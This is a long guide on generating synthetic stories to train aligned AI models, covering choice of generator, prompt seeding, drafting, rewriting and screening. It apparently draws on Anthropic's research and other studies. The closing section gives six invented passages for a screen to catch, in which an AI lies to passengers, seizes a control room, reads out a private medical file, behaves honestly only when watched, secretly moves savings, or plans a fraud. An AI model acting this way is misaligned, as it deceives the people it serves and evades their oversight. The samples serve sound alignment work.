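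A more capable generator isn't necessarily a better one. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite work by Kang and colleagues in which more capable generators often gave worse results. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues generated their chats about ethical dilemmas with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove.

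A generator with a fault may write characters who share it, or a narrator who excuses it. The judge model can reject the cases it detects, but a generator may also pass on traits through text that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. The generator's idea of what an AI is like can also carry over to the successor. So the builder should run candidate generators through the same tests the successor will face, and drop any that do badly, even if they write well.

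### Mixing generators and counting the cost

Using several generators keeps one model's habits from dominating a corpus. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that each model has its own overused phrases and names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma and Elias for some others. If six generators each give a fifth of their heroes one overused name, and the six names differ, each name belongs to about 3.3% of the heroes in an evenly mixed corpus. Tice and colleagues used six generators but did not report testing how much the mixing itself contributed.

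Mixing models cannot remove habits they share. For instance, all six models that Jung and colleagues tested leaned towards style, although they differed more in the kinds of events and characters they chose. The best model for variety also depends on the request, as the title of *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) indicates.

If one generator writes every story about privacy and another writes every story about honesty, the successor may associate each principle with a particular prose style. Assigning each cell of the grid to several generators avoids this. The builder should also record which model wrote each story, so that they can remove one generator's work if they later discover a fault.

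A small project can afford most models, including excellent ones, but anyone generating text for pretraining will probably use small models for most of it. A billion tokens of output from a small assistant costs about $500 through batch services, which charge less for processing requests in bulk and returning the results later. At that rate, the 30 million tokens in Anthropic's later story set would cost $15, and the 11 billion tokens of scenario documents that Tice and colleagues generated would cost $5,500. With a model fifty times as expensive, they would cost $750 and $275,000.

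The price of output excludes some large expenses. If each prompt contains a constitution of 30,000 tokens, 12,000 stories require 360 million tokens of input to produce 30 million tokens of output. Input is cheaper, and many services discount text that is repeated across prompts, but rewriting and screening add further passes. Few companies sell access to their current base models, so most builders who use one have to pay to run an open model on their own or rented machines. They also pay for the drafts they discard.

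### Which generator suits which purpose

A base model is a reasonable choice when the stories are meant to shift a successor model's general expectations about AI characters. Stories for this purpose need varied plots and voices, and it doesn't matter much if one strays from its intended situation as long as the AI behaves well. Anthropic's first set of stories was of this type.

Assistants are better when each story has to match a specification. To fill the 3,600 cells of the grid in the previous section, a generator must reliably write about the principle and deployment it is given. Controlled experiments need the same reliability, because they compare stories that should differ only in the AI's decision. Several small assistants are the practical option for generating billions of tokens.

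Base-then-refine seems most promising for a few thousand stories in which both voice and conduct matter, but for fiction this is still a guess. A builder can test it on a small scale by generating 1,000 stories from base-model drafts and 1,000 from assistant drafts, using the same refiner for both. Training several copies of a small model on each set would show whether results differ more between the sets than between repeated runs on the same set. The judge should come from a different model family than any of the generators.

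## Seeding prompts so that the stories differ

A grid of situations determines what each story is about, but each cell needs several stories. A generator given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write much the same story each time. Builders therefore put different seeds into each prompt, such as a fishing port in one and a tax office in the next.

### Why one prompt keeps giving the same story

A model starts from the same probabilities each time it receives the same prompt. If it gives one plot a probability of 73%, as in the earlier example of preference training, about 73 of every 100 stories will have that plot, however many the builder generates. Typicality bias makes this repetition worse in assistants, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that collecting more preference data doesn't remove the bias.

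Raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance at every step, but it may not make the stories differ enough. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) reported that models asked for children's stories produced a very repetitive set even at high temperature. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so the wording can change a lot while the plot stays the same.

At extreme temperature settings, the writing breaks down. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, and counted only stories of acceptable quality. Ordinary sampling from an open model by OpenAI scored 5.25. The most extreme temperature setting scored 0.03, presumably because almost no story was good enough to count. Other work from 2026 found that neither changing the temperature nor telling the model what to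 avoid increases variety much.

A seed changes the prompt, and therefore which stories the generator is likely to write. The most likely story about a lighthouse is different from the most likely story about a tax office, so varied prompts can produce a varied corpus even if the generator always writes the most likely story for each one.

A program should pick the seeds, because models are bad at choosing at random. When Geng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 choose from its own lists of story ideas, instead of choosing for it with random numbers, the variety score fell from 10.08 to 6.75. Even base models pick 37 disproportionately often when asked for a number between 1 and 100, as people do.

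### From required words to personas

Eldan and Li wanted text simple enough to train very small models. They collected about 1,500 words that a young child would know and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each prompt required a story to use a random noun, verb and adjective, and to include randomly chosen features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. If the three lists were equally long, the words alone would allow 125 million combinations (500 × 500 × 500).

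Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* that lists of topics run out, because nobody can write down every topic at every level of detail. They instead used personas, short descriptions of people. They showed a model web pages and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For example, a guideline on giving injections to children produced the persona of a paediatric nurse.

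Some people leave few traces on the web, so the researchers used a second prompt to generate people who have a close relationship with each persona. For example, the nurse persona produced a child with a chronic illness. The researchers repeated this step six times, removed personas that were too similar, and kept 1,015,863,523 in a collection called Persona Hub. They used it mainly for maths problems, instructions and factual texts. In a story about integrity, a persona could be the narrator, the user or the person who tempts the AI.

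In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) went back to lists, but used more abstract ones. Each prompt combined one of 63 themes, 48 topics, 23 styles and 26 narrative features, which gives about 1.8 million combinations. A third of the prompts also named a type of author, such as a pedant or "someone evil". To vary the openings, each prompt specified the first word's part of speech and initial letter. They generated about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese.

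The newest method, *Gacha Decoding*, has the model write the lists as it goes.

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting and the narrator.
2. For the first decision, it lists distinct options, and a program picks one at random.
3. It does the same for each later decision, with the earlier choices in front of it. Once the setting is ancient Rome, the options might include gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate.
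4. The model proposes several complete plans, the program picks one, and the model writes the story.

This method improves as models get better at following instructions. Across five models in the Qwen 3.5 family, more capable models wrote more varied stories with it, while the raw variety from ordinary sampling hardly changed between the smallest model and the largest dense one. It also produced kinds of story that the other methods missed. For example, when Claude wrote a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, it used the second person only with *Gacha Decoding*. The method needs at least one extra request for every decision.

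### The two Hyperstition recipes

Hyperstition AI seeded its novels with whole plots. Aaron Silverbook first asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT for beat-by-beat summaries of the most popular public-domain fiction of the last hundred years. This gave him about 2,000 plot skeletons, but the process was "brittle" and the models were prone to confusion. The request may have been part of the problem, since most popular fiction from that period is still in copyright. A model asked repeatedly for the most popular books will also keep naming the same ones.

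He took the next 3,000 plots from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. Each generation also received three random tropes from TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions, and the models worked these into the plot.

Silverbook borrowed plots because models handle the structure of long stories badly. A plot skeleton supplies the events that a model would otherwise have to invent from a premise. Readers of a blog had sent in about two hundred plot ideas of their own, but most lacked the step-by-step beginning, middle and end that a model needs. In a borrowed plot, however, another character already makes the big decisions. Huckleberry Finn decides what to do about Jim, and the AI companion can only advise him unless the builder rewrites a turning point so that the AI has to choose.

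The short stories used smaller seeds, together with general writing advice.

| Seed | Examples | What it is likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Historical setting | Song dynasty China, Elizabethan England, the Great Depression | Scenery, and sometimes what is at stake |
| Literary form | Folk tale, journal entry, novel in letters | How the story is told |
| Role of the benevolent being | Adviser, protagonist, community elder | Which decisions it can make |
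| Three constitutional principles | Opposing racism, reducing existential risk | The conflict |
| Random words | Not listed | Details |
| A trope | Drawn from TV Tropes | Events, if the generator builds the plot around it |

Using principles as seeds caused the clearest failure, which was one-dimensional villains. A principle used this way names a vice, and the simplest antagonist is a person with that vice and no other traits. A story against racism seemed to need a very racist man as its villain, and a story about existential risk seemed to need what the makers called "Doctor Apocalypse". They avoided this only some of the time.

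A prompt would probably work better if it described a situation instead of stating a principle. For a story about racism, it might describe a shipping office whose time-saving rule for extending credit excludes every family from one district. The clerk who defends the rule is tired and behind with his work. The benevolent being then has to notice a wrong that nobody intended and persuade the clerk, who has a reasonable complaint of his own.

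### Anthropic's devices

In Anthropic's general documents, most of the planned variety comes from the thousands of subtypes. The company adds some further devices to the prompts.

Claude is banned from using seven common names and has to replace any that are already in the prompt. The preamble also asks for unusual, memorable names wherever a document needs one. But the generator may then overuse other names. Finke and colleagues instead supplied a list of permitted names and let the model choose from it or leave characters unnamed, yet "a girl named Mia" still appears in about 3% of their stories. It is safer to have a program draw each name and put it in the prompt.

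Another method is to request several documents in one session, which Springer and colleagues tested with batches of 2, 8 and 32 responses. *SimpleStories* also used batches, with the same seeds for every story in a batch and an instruction never to start two stories the same way. But earlier stories only help to vary later ones in the same batch. Two batches from the same prompt can both begin with the story the generator is most likely to write, so each batch needs its own seeds.

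The last device is to read a batch, write down what keeps recurring, and add instructions against it. Kutasov and colleagues published such a list for their advice chats. They found that too many of the opening instructions began with "You are", and too many users said "Hi there", introduced themselves by name, or set out their problem in tidy paragraphs with more background than a real person would give. They also listed what to keep, such as the difficult decisions and the wide range of situations. Without that part, a generator might remove the dilemmas while correcting the greetings.

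These instructions made the chats more realistic, but they may not have affected the trained model's conduct. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the prompts, the model's misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the rate from the full process. The scenarios were already varied by then, so this result doesn't show whether a similar step matters for stories written from one short prompt.

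### Counting the combinations

Suppose a builder follows the second Hyperstition recipe with 20 settings, 10 forms, 8 roles and 20 principles. There are 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 ways to choose three principles, so there are 20 × 10 × 8 × 1,140 = 1,824,000 combinations.

If a program draws a random combination for each of 40,000 stories, some combinations will repeat. The stories form about 800 million pairs (40,000 × 39,999 ÷ 2), and each pair has a 1 in 1,824,000 chance of matching, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 439. These would involve roughly 2% of the stories. The program can avoid repeats by recording each combination and drawing again whenever one has already been used.

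Adding a trope makes repeats rarer still. With 1,000 tropes to choose from, the expected number of repeated pairs falls below one.

### Why nearly unique prompts can share a plot

These figures describe the prompts, and the stories can be far more alike. In the same 40,000 draws, about 700,000 pairs share all three principles. If the principles alone decide the plot, the corpus has at most 1,140 plots, each used about 35 times with different surface details. If the generator builds each plot around only the most dramatic of the three principles, there are at most 20 plots, each used an average of 2,000 times. Adding tropes or random words to the prompt reduces this repetition only if they affect what happens in the story.

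*TinyStories* shows how far apart the two counts can be. It had many millions of possible word combinations, but Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories and "a little girl named" in 17%. Their own stories don't use that opening but repeat other phrases, the most common four-word one being "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5% of them.

A sample from Eldan and Li shows that some seeds affect a story more than others. The prompt specified the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. In the story, a girl named Lily decorates her room in an ancient house, thunder shakes it, and the roof falls on her decorations. The thunder and the bad ending determined what happened. "Ancient" only describes the house, and replacing it with "yellow" would probably have changed nothing else.

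Stories about integrity are especially exposed to this problem because so much of each prompt stays the same. The AI faces a temptation, resists it and tells the truth. Moving the harbour story to a railway signal box leaves those events in place. Other seeds would force different ones:

- The clerk finds the record before the AI can report it.
- The harbourmaster refuses to believe the confession.
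- Owning up gets the clerk into worse trouble, because she had covered for the AI.

### Testing whether a seed changes events

A builder can test one kind of seed at a time before generating the full corpus. To test settings, for example, the builder keeps the rest of the prompt the same and generates 20 stories for each of 10 settings. A judge model then reduces each story to a list of events, leaving out names, places and dates. The harbour story becomes "an AI makes a mistake, another person takes the blame, the AI confesses before anyone asks".

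The judge next compares pairs of these lists and decides whether each pair has the same plot. The 200 stories give 1,900 pairs with the same setting and 18,000 with different settings, but a few hundred of each are enough. If 60% of the same-setting pairs share a plot and so do 58% of the different-setting pairs, the settings barely affect the plot. If only 20% of the different-setting pairs share a plot, the settings do affect it. If both percentages are low, the plots vary for some other reason.

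Finke and colleagues tried a simpler check of whether a seed left any trace in the story. They gave a judge model 200 stories and the full lists of seeds, and asked it which seeds each story came from. The judge identified the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. Guessing would have been right less than 5% of the time in each category.

The topic, often scenery such as dinosaurs or pirates, was the easiest to recover. Themes such as betrayal, and features such as a twist ending, should influence the plot more, but they were harder to detect. Some of the gap comes from overlapping labels, since a judge can hardly tell "teamwork" from "cooperation". The researchers regard the figures as lower bounds.

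Labels can also show whether the stories in a corpus differ in what happens or only in details such as setting. Geng and colleagues labelled each story's premise, genre, setting, main character, narrator's point of view, tone, imagery and resolution, and calculated a variety score for each. They reported the average, but the scores for premise and resolution are worth checking separately, because a corpus with hundreds of settings and one resolution could still have a respectable average.

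### Seeds that clash

Random draws sometimes combine seeds that don't work together. A principle about protecting users' data fits badly in a Song dynasty village, and a folk tale has little room for three principles. The generator may then write an incoherent story or leave out one of the seeds.

*SimpleStories* let the generator drop seeds by using phrases such as "if you can" and "where it makes sense". That keeps the stories readable, but the generator will probably drop the least familiar seed, which is the most likely to produce an unusual story. A builder who allows this should have the generator list the seeds it used, outside the story, and count those.

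Rules can prevent the worst clashes before any writing starts. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion artificial personas with a shared list of 1,290 attributes, and its sampling program applies explicit dependencies and compatibility rules. A story builder needs far fewer rules, perhaps only a list of which forms and principles suit each period.

Choosing seeds in order, as in *Gacha Decoding*, makes most such rules unnecessary, because the earlier choices are in the model's context when it lists the next options. It also increased variety. Stories by Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.40 when the model made each decision independently and 10.08 when each decision depended on the earlier ones. Some odd combinations are still worth keeping, because a noir story about generosity, for example, is harder to write from habit than a heartwarming one.

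### Seeds that bring in stereotypes

A short seed leaves the generator to fill in the rest, usually with whatever is most typical. One of the settings in the second Hyperstition recipe is just "modern-day Africa", which covers more than fifty countries. A setting that names a city and a trade, such as a phone repair shop in Kumasi, would leave less to fill in.

Personas have the same weakness. In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to expand one-sentence personas from Persona Hub into full characters. The model turned a writer who documents a pioneer's influence into Eleanor Whitfield, a 42-year-old white woman from Portland, Oregon, with rectangular glasses and her hair in a loose bun. None of these details were in the original sentence. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes synthetic personas as often shallow and simplistic.

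One remedy is to have a program pick the details at random. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model from Meta, describes a pipeline that samples each persona's age, region and five personality scores from fixed distributions. The region weights reflect where AI users live, and the ages are concentrated between 25 and 35, with a minimum of 18. A story corpus would need a different age distribution, because this one would produce no children and few old people.

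The same pipeline can also infer personas from real passages of text, as Persona Hub does. *Synthia* (2025) builds them from social media posts to reduce the demographic bias and internal contradictions of purely invented personas. *Synthia* warns that its personas still reflect patterns in the posts.

In a corpus about integrity, characters' roles matter as much as their descriptions. If the person who tempts the AI is usually a foreign businessman and the person it protects is usually a young woman, the successor may learn that pattern along with the honesty. The builder can prevent this by drawing each character's background separately from their role in the plot and checking the finished stories as well as the prompts.

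### Asking for several candidates with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, whose account of typicality bias appeared in the previous section, proposed verbalized sampling as a way around it. The prompt instructs the model to give several answers, each with a probability, instead of just one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program then draws one from the list.

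The probabilities the model writes down needn't match how often it would produce each answer. Sampling by them can also bring the original problem back. If the model gives a familiar plot 50% and four others 12.5% each, a program that samples by those probabilities will choose the familiar plot half the time. Choosing among the five with equal probability reduces that to a fifth.

Researchers disagree about how well verbalized sampling works. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) calls it a state-of-the-art prompting method and combines it with changes to the model. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found it about as good as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. On one set of questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 94.1% with the plain request and 92.2% when it was also asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model's coverage rose from 96.5% to 97.8%. Geng and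 colleagues also found that plain lists often did better than verbalized sampling, after tuning the number of answers per list.

Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities. For stories, it makes sense to ask for one-sentence plots, since a list of full stories soon becomes too long. But a fixed prompt will keep producing similar lists. A builder who needs 12,000 stories should put different seeds into each request for plots, have a program choose one plot from each list, and then ask for a draft of that story.

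## Drafting and rewriting a story

Once a program has chosen a one-sentence plot, the builder can prompt a model once for the story or divide the work into steps: an outline, a scene plan, a draft, a review against the constitution, a rewrite and a score. Few projects use every step. Anthropic's pipeline writes a draft directly from a document subtype, then reviews and rewrites it in one prompt.

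### The outline and the scene plan

An outline settles the events before the prose is written. Its prompt should contain the situation from the grid, the seeds, the best argument for acting badly, the AI's decision and the downsides of that decision. It should also require an ending because, as Aaron Silverbook found, models are bad at stopping at the right point. The harbour story could end with the harbourmaster taking the AI off the register for a month while she checks its other entries.

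Some evidence suggests that a fuller plan helps keep a long story consistent. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had a judge model look for contradictions. Most models contradicted themselves more often when they started from a minimal plot than when they had an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a fixed beginning and end.

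A mistake in the outline will probably reach the finished story, though. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) notes that inconsistencies in early steps of such methods often carry through to later ones. A judge model can read a hundred-word outline for much less than the price of a whole story, so the outline stage is a good time to check that the AI's decision fits the principle.

The scene plan lists who is present in each scene, what each of them knows, what changes and roughly how long the scene should be. Builders can easily forget to include what the characters know. In the harbour story, only the AI knows that it caused the double booking, so a boat owner who blames the AI in the first letter ruins the plot. A story of 2,000 words has only two or three scenes, so builders can request both the outline and the plan in one prompt.

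### The draft

The drafting prompt should include the plan, the constitution, a target length and the rules for the whole corpus. In Anthropic's version, Kutasov and colleagues tell Claude to quote the constitution where a real document would, such as in a blog post about the constitution, but never to mention it in science fiction. The AI character should act on the principles without citing them.

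Anthropic's ban on invented facts needs rewording for stories, since a story's harbour and boats are invented anyway. The builder wants to avoid false claims about the real world, such as a made-up law or a made-up policy attributed to a real company.

The list of forbidden names in Anthropic's prompt also has limited use. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested several remedies on 20 models and found that fixed ban lists moved the repetition onto new names and more than halved the share of names that real people have. A better method was to have the model write the story with placeholders and then propose several sets of names that suited it. A program then picked one set, favouring names that had been rare so far. This reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

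### Narrating reasons and states of mind

The draft also has to explain why the AI acts as it does, because Kutasov and colleagues wanted fiction that narrates the AI's reasons. In their work on chats, responses with good ethical reasoning had already proved better training data than responses that merely declined to misbehave. To get these responses, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction while it answered and deleted the instruction before training. In the most effective version, they told Claude to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unfair rules and leave the final decision to humans.

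Two of the published responses show the difference. In one, written without the extra instruction, an AI that inspects fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its answer on the rival's safety record and dismisses sabotage in one sentence. In the other, an AI could falsify its own performance data to avoid losing an unfair comparison. It explains that this would be deception, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and decides to record its objection and raise it through the proper channels. Neither AI misbehaves, but the second response's reasoning would also apply to a different temptation.

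For the later story set, Anthropic wanted the AI characters to show good "mental health", meaning skills such as setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying composed in difficult conversations. The narration shows how the character ought to experience a scene, for example through an inner monologue or an account of how it deals with an emotion. Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that a model's idea of a character draws heavily on human psychology, so a character with these skills might behave well in unfamiliar situations, as a stable person tends to. In the harbour story, the AI could admit its mistake without calling itself worthless, and let the harbourmaster be angry without pleading with her.

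The researchers believe that the psychological content matters, but they aren't sure it's necessary. They compared training mixtures with and without the stories, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the psychological content from the effect of having stories at all. A builder could investigate this by generating two versions of each story, with the same events and dialogue, and narrating the inner life in only one.

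### Review, rewrite and score

In Anthropic's fourth layer, a fresh instance of Claude reviews the draft and rewrites it. A fresh instance hasn't just written the draft, so it may be less inclined to defend it. Its prompt contains:

- the constitution and the draft
- the purpose of the corpus, which is to resemble the text that a well-aligned model might have learned from
- an instruction to judge only the part of the constitution that the document is about, and not to object that the rest is missing
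- a warning to look for invented facts about the world
- an output format, in which Claude first lists the problems and then gives the complete new version between tags

Claude may return the draft unchanged if it's already good, and the prompt says most drafts will need only minor edits. It also says a filter comes afterward, so Claude should improve even a very bad draft as much as it can.

A builder has to change this prompt before using it for stories. It forbids documents written from Claude's perspective, which could rule out a story that an AI character tells in its own letters. It also calls for prose that reads as if a model that had absorbed the constitution wrote it. That may suit an essay, but in a story it could make the insurer and the harbourmaster sound like the AI. A story reviewer also needs the outline, to see which events must stay, and questions about the plot, such as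 whether the AI acts before it is about to be caught, whether the tempter has a real argument, and whether the AI gives up anything.

In the fifth layer, Claude scores the finished document for consistency with the constitution, and the pipeline filters documents by score. For a story, the scoring prompt should contain the constitution, the finished text, a description of each point on the scale, and a request to quote the passage that most affected the score. It shouldn't contain the earlier draft, because a story can be much better than its draft and still be bad.

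Scoring drafts can't replace rewriting them. When Kutasov and colleagues selected responses with the preference model that they used to reward Claude in ordinary training, the results were even worse than with a simple check that the assistant hadn't misbehaved. They think the preference model was poor at judging conduct in these situations. A filter can also only choose among the drafts it receives, so it can't add a good reason for the AI's decision if none of them gives one.

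### What the rewrite contributed

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic measured the value of rewriting on the company's advice chats. Claude drafted each user's question, then reviewed and rewrote it. Claude then answered the question with an extra instruction to follow the constitution, and a fresh instance rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The researchers left out one rewriting step at a time and trained a model on each version of the data.

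| Version of the advice data | Misalignment rate after training |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | About 1% |
| Without the rewrite of the question | 2% |
| Without the rewrite of the answer | 19% |

Only rewriting the answer made a clear difference. Without it, the rate was not far below the 22% the researchers measured on their honeypots before any of this training.

These were chat transcripts, and Anthropic has published no equivalent test for fiction. The lesson probably carries over: a model's first draft may contain the right action but weak reasons, and rewriting it with the standard in view can fix the reasons. The size of the effect may differ, because in a chat the rewritten text is the assistant's own answer, which is exactly what the trained model has to imitate, while much of a story describes the setting and other characters.

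Two other facts suggest that rewriting could have a smaller effect on stories. Anthropic's first stories reduced misconduct, even though it describes no rewriting step for them. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, wrote the chats, and Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could draft and rewrite the answer in one step. A builder with a strong generator should therefore check whether a separate rewrite improves the stories enough to justify the extra step.

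### One paragraph through the loop

This invented paragraph comes from the first draft of the AI's letter to the harbourmaster:

> I made the error in the register, and I feel responsible for telling you because trust depends on transparency. The insurer's questions would soon have revealed the error. I was not tempted to hide it. I am confident that we will be stronger for this.

The reviewer has the outline and the constitution, and objects to four things:

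1. The AI mentions that the insurer would have found out anyway. This makes the confession look like prudence.
2. The letter doesn't say what the mistake was, so the harbourmaster can't check it.
3. The AI claims to feel no temptation, although the outline says that it could have altered the register unseen. The reader has no way to tell what its honesty cost.
4. The clerk, who has taken the blame, has disappeared from the letter.

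The rewrite keeps the confession and changes nearly everything around it:

> You sent Wenna home because two boats turned up for berth nine. I had promised it to both of them. I read the departures for the wrong week, so I thought the first boat would be gone. Nobody else can see that entry, and I could have changed it before you woke. I thought about it for longer than I'd like, because you may not want me to keep the register after this. That's your decision. I've left the entry as it was so that you can check it. Please ring Wenna tonight, because she still thinks she did it.

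The AI now has something to lose, and the reasons it gives are about the people involved. It also lets the harbourmaster decide its future without giving a speech about human oversight. The riskiest sentence is the one about the AI thinking for longer than it would like, because a strict reviewer could call that a flaw in its character. Without that sentence, though, the story wouldn't show the AI feeling the temptation that the register presents.

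### Longer stories

That letter is from a story of about 2,000 words, close to the length Anthropic chose. Anthropic's later set averages 2,500 tokens, or roughly 1,800 words, per story. The stories in Hyperstition's second corpus are about 10,000 words long, and its novels are about 169,000 tokens, or some 120,000 words. Anthropic's set has 30 million tokens, the equivalent of fewer than 180 novels of that length.

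Longer stories are prone to additional faults. Aaron Silverbook saw plot threads disappear and characters' names get mixed up in the novels, and the phrase "the words hung between them" could appear a dozen times in one book. Li, Guo and colleagues list abandoned plot elements and confused names among 19 types of error. They found that contradictions were most common in facts and timelines and tended to appear around the middle of a story.

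The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52 per 10,000 words. At that rate, about one in eleven stories of Anthropic's length would contain a contradiction, and a novel would contain about six. The true numbers could be much higher, because the counts depend heavily on the judge. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used a different judge and counted about eight per 10,000 words in stories that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote in one pass.

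Models also miss the requested length. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in one pass, only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the target, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Most remedies therefore have the model write one chapter at a time, but it then needs some record of what has already happened in the story.

Silverbook tried many pages of writing advice, step-by-step plotting, editorial passes for consistency, and switching models mid-book, but judged the result only "half-decent". Two research systems check drafts in a more structured way. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) reviews the whole script for structural problems, then reviews each scene, and then revises the affected places together. *ConWriter* (2026) checks and repairs the text during writing, and reports that even strong models become inconsistent in long stories.

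Wan and Chen's method keeps a record of each character's present state, the events so far, and the story's unfulfilled promises, such as an unanswered question. After each chapter, the model updates the record and crosses off any promises that chapter fulfilled. It can also search earlier chapters. The researchers compared this method with a common alternative, in which the model rewrites a plain summary after every chapter.

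| Model | Story length | Contradictions per 10,000 words with a summary | With the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 words | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100,000 words | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For the stronger model, the record made no real difference at 10,000 words but a clear difference at 100,000. The judge belongs to the DeepSeek family, so comparisons within each model are more reliable than comparisons between the two. With DeepSeek, a 10,000-word story cost about $0.17 with the record and $0.02 in one pass, or $6,800 and $800 for 40,000 stories.

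Neither a record nor an outline prevents stock phrases. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found the words "heart hammered ribs" about 1,200 times as often in the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human writing. They warn that telling a model to avoid certain words can make it use them more. Their program checks the text as the model writes, goes back to the start of any banned phrase and has the model generate new text from there. It handled more than 8,000 patterns without harming quality. However, it slowed generation by 69% to 96% and needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

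A builder can avoid most of these problems by keeping the stories short. A story about integrity needs one hard decision, with enough before it to make the temptation real and enough after it to show what was given up. Longer stories make sense when time is part of the pressure, for example when an AI hides a small error and has to keep up the lie for months. Hyperstition's *Special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* suspects that the 10,000-word stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy and not repetitive enough to train a model well.

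### What repeated rewriting removes

Rewriting that improves a character's reasons can also damage the prose. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 short personal stories by human writers. All three models moved the writing in the same direction on all 13 measures of style he chose. When he asked them simply to improve the stories, contractions fell by 31% and dashes more than quadrupled. The revised stories also resembled one another more than the originals did, which matters for a corpus that relies on thousands of seeds for variety.

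Causal words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer, while abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common. A rewrite like this would make the harbour letter more like its first draft, replacing the AI's reasons with a remark about transparency. When van Nuenen asked the models to preserve the author's voice, the changes shrank by about a third on average, but causal words still declined.

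A model may change a draft's meaning even when given a narrow instruction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise student essays about self-driving cars, sometimes telling them to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps".

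Both studies examined single revisions of human writing. A machine-written draft already has much of the machine style, so it may lose less in revision. If each pass removed 31% of the contractions, three passes would leave about a third of them, but later passes probably change less than the first.

Rewriting is especially likely to remove doubt from stories about integrity. A reviewer told to make a story as aligned as possible can easily treat hesitation as a fault. On a second pass, it might delete the harbour AI's admission that it thought about altering the register, and on a third, it might have the harbourmaster thank the AI for its honesty. Each edit looks like an improvement on its own, but after all of them the AI faces no temptation and suffers no consequences for its honesty. Anthropic's most effective extra instruction for chats called for expressing uncertainty openly, which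 is a reason to keep doubt in stories too.

The simplest protection is to rewrite only once and give the reviewer a list of things it must keep, including the AI's hesitation, the tempter's argument and each character's way of speaking. The reviewer can fix small faults by replacing exact passages instead of rewriting the whole story. Wan and Chen give their model a tool for this and forbid it from using the tool to polish style. The choice of rewriter also matters, since GPT-5.4 changed the personal stories less than half as much as Gemini did. Before processing the whole corpus, a builder can rewrite a hundred drafts and compare the contractions, causal words and moments of doubt in the two versions.

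## Screening out mixed messages and hidden misconduct

A rewritten story can still teach a model something the builder doesn't want. The AI may misbehave while the narrator approves, or behave well for a reason that wouldn't apply in other situations. Builders therefore screen the finished stories before training on them. A judge model does most of the reading because there are too many stories for people to read.

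### Six faults

Each of these invented passages has one fault that a screen should catch.

1. The AI deceives people for a good end and earns praise. "The AI told the passengers that the engine had failed, because the truth about the storm would have frightened them. They still drink to its kindness every winter."
2. The AI seizes authority and everything goes well. "The council was still arguing when the AI locked the control room and opened the sluices. By morning the valley was safe, and nobody asked for the keys back."
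3. The AI obeys an abusive order, and the story calls this loyalty. "Tarrant told the AI to read the porter's medical file aloud to the whole kitchen, and it read every page. He had never had a more loyal servant."
4. The AI acts well only because somebody is watching. "The AI was about to round down the weight of the catch when it noticed the inspector's camera. It entered the true figure."
5. The narration contradicts the act. "The AI kept nothing from the family. It waited until they were asleep before it moved their savings."
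6. The rejected misdeed is more vivid than the choice. "It could loop the camera for forty seconds, copy the old man's shaky signature and have the money abroad before he finished his tea. It decided not to."

A judge that looks mainly at outcomes will pass the stories about the storm and the sluices because both end well. Those good endings are a problem because they make the lie and the takeover look justified. The story about Tarrant can also pass because its AI follows human instructions, and a carelessly written rubric may count all obedience as acceptance of oversight.

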